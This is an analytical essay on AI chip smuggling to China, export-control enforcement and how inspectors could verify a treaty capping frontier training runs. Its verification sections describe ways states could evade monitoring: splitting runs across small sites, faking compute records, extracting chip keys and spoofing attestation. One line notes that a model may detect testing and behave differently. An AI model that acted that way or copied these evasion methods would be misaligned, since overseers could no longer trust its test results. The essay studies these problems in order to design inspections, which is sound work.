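If half of the alleged chips reached China and a quarter of all smuggling has been detected, the total smuggled would be 560,000 chips. At a detection rate of 10 percent, it would be 1.4 million, and at 80 percent, 175,000. Epoch considers this whole range of rates possible. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so Epoch based its median of about 25 percent partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

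Two cases also account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged chips. One is a prosecution over servers worth $2.5 billion. The other is a discrepancy that Bloomberg found at a Singaporean cloud company, which had imported at least 136,000 chips but had only about 86,000 in the data centres that Nvidia checked. The missing chips may be in China, but nobody has proved it.

Epoch's other estimate multiplies the number of sellers of banned chips in China by the number each sells. Reporters found roughly 70 to 100 sellers in 2024. The number of chips each sells is much less certain, and Epoch assumed a range of about 200 to 12,000 a year. This method gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 for the method based on allegations.

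*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. Epoch's estimate for that year is fairly close, but it only weakly confirms CNAS's because Epoch borrowed much of its model of the sellers from CNAS. Even Epoch's lower bound is a lot of chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's legal purchases from foreign suppliers at just over 460,000 H100-equivalents, so smugglers may have supplied more than legal sellers did.

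### Two prosecutions and a small agency

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send AI servers to China. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. Prosecutors also accuse the defendants of showing auditors, and later government inspectors, non-working replicas of servers that had already been shipped out.

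The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that one of the three, a contractor linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer, has pleaded guilty. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself and must still prove their case against the other two defendants.

The other prosecution involved a Houston company and its owner, who both pleaded guilty in October 2025. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Investigators seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash in the wider operation. Epoch counts only 1,776 chips from the Houston case as having reached China, so the amount in a press release can be much larger than the amount that reached China. But a conviction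 does not recover the chips that were smuggled successfully, and in the Super Micro case prosecutors announced the charges about ten months after the alleged shipments.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the controls, along with controls on many other goods, from software to aircraft parts. It has had roughly 500 to 600 employees in recent years, with only about a dozen export control officers abroad. Its budget was $191 million in 2025, and the White House asked for $313 million for 2026. CNAS estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million from three reported deals, more than double the $55 million that BIS had for enforcement in a year. More inspectors would help, but they would also need to be able to tell replicas from real hardware.

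### Renting chips in other countries

Chinese companies could also use advanced chips without smuggling them. An October 2023 rule restricted exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. It was unclear whether this covered a data centre in Malaysia that rented its chips to a Chinese company. Many companies assumed it did not, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

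BIS released a rule on remote access to AI chips on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company based in China access to more than 12 million TPP. The rule also covers companies with a Chinese parent and those from other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, which allows modest commercial use but not training a frontier model in one place.

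The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Rented chips are hard to police because no hardware crosses a border when a customer logs in. Exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers, but a shell company can hide its owner. However, a data centre can cut off a customer within minutes once a breach is discovered, whereas a chip that has reached Shenzhen can't be recovered. Operators also have a reason to obey the rules because they want to buy Nvidia's next chips.

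BIS maintains that the 2023 rule prohibited such rentals all along. Companies that relied on the earlier silence will probably dispute this. China's commerce ministry has promised countermeasures without saying what they will be, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

### Can China make its own?

China also designs and makes AI chips, mainly through Huawei and SMIC. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* identifies two bottlenecks. China lacks the best manufacturing equipment, so mass-producing chips costs it more. The software for Chinese chips is also unstable and poorly documented, while developers elsewhere have used Nvidia's for years. CNAS counted 22 notable models with known hardware that were developed entirely in China by 2025, and only two of them had been trained on Chinese chips.

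Even TSMC has been an imperfect barrier. According to CNAS, American officials were investigating its role in making chips for Huawei, which has been under separate American restrictions since 2019.

Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could benefit their Chinese competitors. This is plausible, because Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy from suppliers such as Huawei, which can spend the money on research. But China also held back purchases of the H200s that the United States was willing to sell, so looser controls would not necessarily keep China dependent on American chips.

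### Can a chip prove where it is?

CNAS recommends several remedies, including rewards for whistleblowers and a duty to notify BIS whenever a controlled chip changes hands abroad. Its most technical proposal is location verification, in which a chip regularly proves that it is not in China.

A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a private key, a secret code stored inside the chip, and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the time sets a limit on the distance:

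distance ≤ signal speed × response time ÷ 2

In a fibre-optic cable, a signal covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a message and gets a reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 km, because the signal has to travel there and back. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. The chip's owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but not closer.

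This would have made the replicas in the Super Micro case useless, because a replica has no key and cannot respond. It would also show BIS which exporters' chips had stopped responding. But Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted the private key could use a device in Singapore to respond for a chip in China. They think chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on this method. Location checks also cannot detect illegal rentals, since a chip in Malaysia can report its location correctly while a company in Beijing rents it.

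In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on controlled chips within six months of becoming law. CNAS thinks BIS could act without a new law by making regular proof of location a condition of export licences. The rule of November 2026 relies mainly on checking customers instead.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, objected in August 2025 that hidden access or a "kill switch" in its chips would help hackers. He was right to worry about a mechanism that can disable chips remotely, since an attacker who took control of it could shut down hospitals or banks. His objection is weaker against a check that only reports a chip's location. Later that year, Nvidia developed optional software that could help customers determine where their chips are.

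In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking. Chinese buyers would have a similar reason to distrust any chip that reports to an American server. That distrust may not matter much to officials who want China to have fewer American chips. It matters more in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, where a customer who does not intend to smuggle chips might still prefer one that does not report its location.

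### How much have the controls slowed China?

According to Epoch, smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025 and 3 percent of the world's. This implies that China had about 9 percent of the world's AI compute, a small share for the second-largest economy. The controls may not explain the whole gap with the United States, because American companies might have outspent Chinese ones on chips anyway. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

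Smuggling also raises the price of chips. One smuggler handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip, and Epoch notes that smuggled hardware can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A buyer who pays double gets half as much compute for the same budget. However, the Financial Times reported in September 2024 that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, so the higher prices did not affect every developer.

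A small amount of smuggling can matter more for AI than it did for the ozone layer. If smugglers supply 3 percent of the world's CFCs, they cause roughly 3 percent of the damage. But 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are about as much compute as xAI had at the end of 2025, which would be enough for a leading laboratory if one developer had them all. Smugglers sold them to many buyers, though, some of whom ordered only a few hundred chips at a time.

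Chinese developers have nevertheless built very capable models. Kimi K2.7, for example, found the same software flaws as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests. The controls have therefore not kept China from developing abilities that worried American officials, but they have probably left Chinese companies with less compute for experiments and for serving customers, which can delay new models without preventing them.

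The length of that delay also depends on American policy. The US government had licensed the 600,000 H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong. Together, these chips offer almost as much compute as Epoch thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

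## A treaty limiting the training of frontier models: what inspectors would need to see

Export controls can reduce the number of chips a country has, but they don't limit what it trains with them. A treaty could limit training if each side could check the other's compliance. For example, the United States, China and other countries could agree that developers must declare in advance every training run of more than 10²⁶ operations and let inspectors monitor it.

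No such treaty exists. The threshold comes from a 2023 order by President Biden, which required American developers to report runs of that size until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. A stricter treaty could ban these runs. Inspectors would need much the same evidence for either version, because both would require them to find out what large groups of chips are doing.

### How many chips and days a run takes

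The length of a run depends on the number of chips and their speed:

days = total operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per day)

An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on the 16-bit numbers that developers often use in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so we assume they achieve 40 percent of this speed. Each chip performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a day, so a run at the threshold takes about 2.9 million chip-days (a chip-day is one chip working for one day).

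| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 8 years |
| 10,000 | about 290 days |
| 30,000 | about 97 days |
| 100,000 | about 29 days |

Running and cooling 30,000 H100s would take roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes use, so the training run would need a large facility. At $2 an hour per chip, renting the chips for the run would cost about $140 million.

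A developer with 100,000 chips could start and finish a training run between two quarterly inspections. Inspectors cannot undo a finished run, because the developer can copy the weights and hide them on a few hard drives. They would have to detect a run while it was still under way, so occasional visits would not be enough.

### Counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin counting chips immediately if governments let them in. They would visit each data centre and install cameras to check that no chips leave. These visits would show how much computing power a country has and where, but they need not reveal any model weights or code.

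Inspectors could then draw up a balance like the one for uranium:

missing chips = chips supplied − chips at declared sites − chips scrapped

Suppose suppliers' records show that a country has received the equivalent of one million H100s. Inspectors count 950,000 at declared sites, and the country proves that it scrapped 20,000. The missing 30,000 could complete a training run at the threshold in a little over three months. Inspectors could therefore account for 97 percent of the chips and still miss a violation.

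The chip supply figures also have to be accurate. If one developer had all the chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China by the end of 2025, it could complete such a run in less than five days. Tamper-proof location checks could help track chips sold in the future and would reveal less than an inspector's visit.

A developer could get around an exemption for small data centres by splitting a training run between them. Six sites with 5,000 chips each could do the work of one with 30,000, if splitting the run lost little efficiency. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume that the loss would be very small, and conclude that a treaty has to cover small sites too. They also note that the most powerful gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so inspectors might have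 to track these gaming chips or have manufacturers limit what they can do.

Armies will be especially reluctant to show inspectors their computers. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors can visit the data centres without seeing the equipment. They also suggest researching data centres built into containers, which an army could move to a secret place while some form of monitoring continued.

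### Checking what the chips computed

A chip count shows a data centre's capacity, but inspectors also need to know how the chips were used. One method is compute accounting, in which the operator records every job and inspectors verify as much of the record as they can. The operator then has to show that the unverified chip time is too little for a forbidden training run.

A data centre with 100,000 chips provides 9 million chip-days in 90 days. If inspectors verify 80 percent of that time, 1.8 million chip-days remain, which is less than the 2.9 million that a run at the threshold needs. But ten such data centres would leave 18 million unverified chip-days, enough for six runs. In a country with one million chips, a single run at the threshold takes less than 1 percent of a year's chip time. Inspectors would therefore have to account for more than 99 percent of that time to rule out a run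 spread across the country and over the year.

To verify a record, inspectors can pick random pieces of the declared work and repeat them on computers they trust. Large lies are easy to catch this way. If an operator with 90,000 chips uses 30,000 of them for a secret run and invents records to cover it, a third of its declared work never happened, and the chance that ten random checks would all miss the invented work is less than 2 percent.

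A careful cheater could report real work but split one large run into several declared jobs, each below the threshold. Inspectors would therefore have to check whether one job started from the weights another had produced. The cheater could also design code and data to pass the spot checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the RAND research institute that has not yet been peer reviewed, lists tests for such tricks among the problems researchers still have to solve. Even when a developer is honest, a chip that repeats a calculation may give a slightly different result, because it may add and round the numbers in a different order.

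Inspectors could also attach network taps and power meters to the data centre. The taps would intercept the data that chips exchange and compare it with what the declared jobs should produce. The meters would give an estimate of the total work, which should match the sum of the declared jobs. Baker and colleagues think both could work with existing chips, but nobody has built a complete system and let experts try to cheat it. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors can identify a job from power use alone if a government is trying to disguise it. They expect better results if inspectors can see the code for a while, but developers want to keep the code secret.

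Limits on data links would reveal much less. Inspectors would check that the chips are in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a slow one to the outside. A group could still answer users' questions, since a text answer takes only a few kilobytes. But in ordinary large-scale training, the groups exchange updates for all the weights at every step. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, one exchange is 200 gigabytes. Over a link of 100 megabits a second, that takes about four and a half hours, so 10,000 training steps would take about five years.

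Scher and Thiergart find this approach especially promising because it needs only small changes to existing technology and no access to code. But in 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind trained small language models in separate groups that exchanged updates only once every 500 steps. If that method worked for the larger model, its exchanges would take less than four days in total. The limit would then have to be far stricter, close to the minimum needed for text answers, and inspectors would have to make sure that nobody installed a second cable.

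### Can a country prove compliance without revealing its models?

Most of these checks become easier if inspectors can see weights, training data and code, but no government would let a rival see its most advanced models. Harack and colleagues describe a way for computers to do the checking so that no person on the other side sees the secrets:

1. While the chips work, trusted hardware records digital fingerprints, called cryptographic commitments, of the weights, data and code. The owner can later use them to prove that it has handed over the same files.
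2. The countries jointly build a neutral data centre, inspect all its hardware and keep watching it.
3. The developer sends its files there in encrypted form, and the centre compares them with the commitments.
4. The centre runs the agreed checks, which can include secret tests from the inspecting country, and releases only the results.

The inspecting country might learn, for instance, that a run used 4 × 10²⁵ operations and that its weights did not come from an earlier undeclared run, but it would not learn how the developer trained the model.

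The commitments could come from confidential computing, a feature of some current AI chips that prevents the computer's operator from reading the data being processed. In 2025 Christoph Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge used similar protected hardware to run standard benchmarks on a Llama 3.1 model. The method is meant to protect both the developer's and the auditor's secrets.

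Protecting such a system from a government is much harder. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix built a device for less than $1,000 that reads the traffic between a processor and its memory. They used it to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems, and could fake the proof that an Nvidia chip was running in its confidential mode. The attack requires physical access to the computer, which an ordinary hacker usually lacks but a government has in every data centre on its territory. So sealed enclosures, cameras and inspectors would have to keep the owner away from its own machines.

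New security features on the chips would also raise a problem of trust because, according to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. The United States would have to trust Huawei's chips, and China would have to trust Nvidia's. Simpler devices outside the chips, such as special network equipment, could be made with older methods that both sides can inspect or carry out together. Harack and colleagues think these devices might take only months of focused work to design and install, but admit the difficulty and cost of using them at scale are unclear.

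The neutral data centre may be the hardest part politically. It would briefly hold both countries' most valuable models, so one break-in could do more damage than years of ordinary inspections. Harack and colleagues think a realistic plan for one still needs further research.

### Making sure inspectors test the right model

If the treaty also required safety tests, a developer could submit a weaker or safer model and keep the real one elsewhere. Inspectors could also use the fingerprints to compare the weights they tested with those produced by the declared run and those now used to serve users. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions of this to be available soon, though existing chips may not be secure against a determined government.

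A matching fingerprint proves only that the inspectors tested the right file. The model may still detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Baker and colleagues also point out that a verified score does not show whether the rule was worth having, because someone still has to decide what score is safe enough.

To control what happens after a test, inspectors would need to know about every copy in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights under strong security in one closely monitored data centre. This would be impossible if the developer published the weights.

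### Finding sites that nobody declared

None of the devices described so far would help at a data centre that inspectors don't know about. To find it, inspectors would have to rely on missing chips, satellite images, intelligence services and people who work there.

A large training run needs engineers, electricians, managers and suppliers, any of whom might reveal a violation. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, so governments could start them quickly. But Baker and colleagues can't say how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about the violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. An engineer in a country that imprisons its critics would need a safe way to report and perhaps a way to leave the country. Interviews could also expose legitimate secrets, such as how a laboratory prepares its data.

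Baker and colleagues recommend combining six largely independent kinds of evidence: features on the chips, network taps, other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. If each of three methods missed a secret site 30 percent of the time and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it only 2.7 percent of the time. In practice, the failures would probably be related, because a government that can hide a building from satellites can also choose loyal staff and prepare them for interviews.

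Scher and Thiergart expect most of the methods they examined to need years of research. But they think many agreements would be feasible at short notice, because governments could use physical inspections in place of the missing technology. These inspections would require much more access, and each additional inspector could be a spy. Harack and colleagues judge that rules for data centres cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort.

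### Koonin's case against a nuclear-style agency

Koonin (2026) argues in *Regulating AI Development* that no amount of effort would produce an AI version of the IAEA. Koonin is a physicist and former US energy official at Stanford's Hoover Institution. He accepts that governments can regulate the use of AI at home and objects only to attempts to limit AI development worldwide.

He starts with the physical evidence that makes nuclear inspections possible. A country that wants a bomb needs uranium or plutonium and large plants, so inspectors have places to visit and materials to weigh. An AI model is a file that anyone can copy in seconds, and the computers that train it can also be used for advertising or science. He writes that nobody can tell from the outside whether rented computers are training a model with 70 billion weights or forecasting the weather.

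This is largely true of an observer outside the building, but his example is too small for the treaty. Engineers estimate the work in a training run with a simple rule:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × fragments of training text

Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion fragments of text would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or 6 percent of the threshold. Even this run would occupy 2,000 H100s for three months. A run at the threshold is 16 times as large, and inspectors would look for it from inside the data centre. Inspectors of uranium centrifuges deal with a similar ambiguity by checking what happens inside the plant.

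Koonin's next premise is that the necessary knowledge is public. The main methods are in published papers, capable open models are free, and in his view a determined person needs only a credit card and a cloud account. This is a good argument against banning small models or the modification of existing ones, but a poor one about frontier training, because that costs well over $100 million and the cloud provider would know the customer.

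Koonin also compares AI with biological weapons. Governments can at least screen orders for dangerous DNA, and a country that vaccinated its population against a rare disease would attract attention. He finds nothing equivalent for AI, but chips are an obvious candidate because only a few companies make them and inspectors can count them. He anticipates this objection and answers that chips are commercially available. That is much less true of 30,000 chips than of one or a hundred, and governments that agreed on a treaty could require sellers to report such large purchases.

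Koonin's argument from self-interest is harder to answer. He writes that countries keep agreements when the sacrifice is small and break them when it becomes large. Advanced AI could bring military as well as economic advantages, so the temptation to cheat would grow with the technology. He also claims that democracies would obey openly, while authoritarian governments could choose whether to obey. That claim assumes that inspections cannot work, so better verification would weaken it. But verification only reveals a breach, and the other countries would still need a response that harms the cheater more than cheating benefits it. The Montreal Protocol does not refute Koonin, because its members could buy substitutes for CFCs at a tolerable price.

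Koonin's final premise is about the benefits of AI. Few people lose anything when a country gives up nuclear weapons, but doctors, farmers and programmers would all lose something if AI stopped improving. He doubts that any government could resist their demands for long. A limit on new training runs would leave existing models in use, so a hospital would keep the diagnostic software it has. Pressure to lift the limit would build later, as people came to believe that a larger model could cure a disease or double their income.

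Koonin recommends narrow agreements instead of a comprehensive treaty, and thinks they are easier to verify. His examples cover AI that helps to design biological weapons, attacks against nuclear command systems, and autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Harack and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about autonomous weapons. They expect only limited verification even after five years, because an inspector would have to examine software inside mobile military equipment, whereas a data centre stays in one place. The case for narrow agreements therefore rests more on their political appeal, since fewer people profit from the banned activity.

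### What happens when algorithms improve

The most serious objection to the treaty is that training runs far below its 10²⁶ compute threshold may later produce models as capable as those that now require runs above it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. If C₀ is the compute needed today, the amount needed after t months is:

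C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/8)

After five halvings, or 40 months, training a model to the level that now takes 30,000 chips a little over three months would take fewer than 1,000 chips for the same time. At the ends of the range, five halvings would take about two years or almost six. Faster chips would reduce the number needed further.

These estimates come from past models and may not hold for future ones. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued that much of the measured progress came from methods that save the most compute in very large runs. If so, small developers gain less than average from better algorithms. But developers can still add abilities without a run above the threshold by improving a model after its main training, letting it think longer before answering, or distilling it from a larger model.

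Better algorithms would weaken the treaty because permitted runs just under the threshold would produce ever stronger models. Governments could lower the threshold regularly, but each reduction would bring more data centres under inspection. If governments halved the threshold five times, inspectors would have to look for groups of about 1,000 chips, which can fit in an ordinary commercial building.

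Harack and colleagues allow five years to build a reliable system for data centres, and that delay makes this worse. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight months, fewer than 200 H100s could by then match today's threshold run in a little over three months. A treaty that took effect then could still limit the most capable models of its day, which would presumably still need large sites, but it would have little chance of keeping today's level of ability away from a determined country.

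Harack and colleagues assume that algorithms will improve rapidly and believe their methods would still work, because they plan to monitor small data centres as well as large ones. They may be right technically, but installing trusted equipment in every small data centre would cost far more and affect many more businesses than monitoring a few dozen giant ones.

Governments could also try to restrict research on better algorithms. A draft treaty published in November 2025 by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, would include such a restriction. This would be even harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a researcher can test many ideas on a few computers and remember the results. The treaty's main benefit may therefore be a delay of several years in which nobody trains much larger models. That delay could be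 valuable if governments used it to make AI safer, but a threshold alone could not provide a permanent limit.

### A ban on superintelligence or a slower pace

The draft treaty belongs to a wider campaign against superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an organization concerned with catastrophic risks, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Tens of thousands of people signed it. In November 2026 Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari urged Congress to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

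Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, so a ban has to use a proxy that inspectors can measure. Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 10²⁴ operations, one-hundredth of the threshold in the example. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known supporters of a ban, went further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggesting that nobody should have more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight H100s would need about 1,000 years for a run of 10²⁶ operations, so algorithms would have to become far more efficient before eight chips could match such a run in a practical amount of time. But eight chips fit in a single server, and no inspection system comes close to finding every unregistered server.

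In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed slowing AI development without stopping it. According to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*, he wants independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the leading developers and more international cooperation, so that safety work can keep up.

A ban requires more certainty from inspections than a pacing agreement does. If supporters of a ban are right that a single superintelligent system could kill everyone, inspectors have to catch every prohibited training run. Under a pacing agreement, a hidden run would give the cheater a lead of some months, and the others could respond by speeding up, so imperfect inspections are more useful. A government would still demand strict inspections if it feared that a rival's lead of a few months could decide the next war.

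An agreement to warn each other of serious AI incidents would require even less. Two governments could set up a hotline in weeks, without inspectors. But each government would decide what to report. A laboratory that lost control of a model might hide this from its own ministry, and the ministry might hide it from the rival government. Harack and colleagues considered a more ambitious version, in which countries could verify that others are detecting and responding to emergencies in their computers. They do not think this is possible today and give it a "maybe" after five years.

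### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

So far the United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to create a channel for reporting incidents, which they announced after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House wrote "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for all AI, while the Chinese text used "AI".

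On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning that their interests "will not always coincide". Sharing test methods would help a later treaty, because inspectors would need tests that both sides accept, but it does not require either country to test anything or to stop if the results are bad.

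Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Xi said the two countries should work together against safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump told other leaders at the summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. But in a television interview he said that both he and Xi wanted moderate safety rules (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). When a journalist asked what minimal safeguards would mean, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz, *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

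After the meeting, Bessent announced an understanding that people must always take part in major military decisions involving AI. He described it as separate from the competition between the two countries, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA notes that it appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. The two governments would also have to decide which operations count as major and whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation within two seconds has taken part.

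China's government supports international rules in principle but rejects limits it regards as aimed at China. In his essay calling for a slower pace, Amodei also asked the United States to keep restricting chip sales to China. A foreign ministry spokesman responded by warning against "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). In the same report, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation on safety could look like while the United States is restricting China's access to compute.

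One possible answer is a trade in which China would get more chips and the United States would get more information about their use. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how buyers use its chips, it would not have to ban sales to whole countries. The offer may have come too late to be very attractive, because China already prefers to build its own chips. A treaty would have to cover those chips as well.

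The scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China has made talks harder. Guo Shan, an economist at the consultancy Hutong Research, told CNA that the chance of talks on AI safety had probably narrowed, because China sees an internal fight in Washington and doesn't know whom to talk to.

At home, the Trump administration relies on a voluntary accord with American AI companies. On 3 December, officials and six companies set deadlines for carrying it out. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to set up minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Auditors who gain experience inside these companies could later help design inspections, but the accord does not bind Chinese developers. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in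 mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
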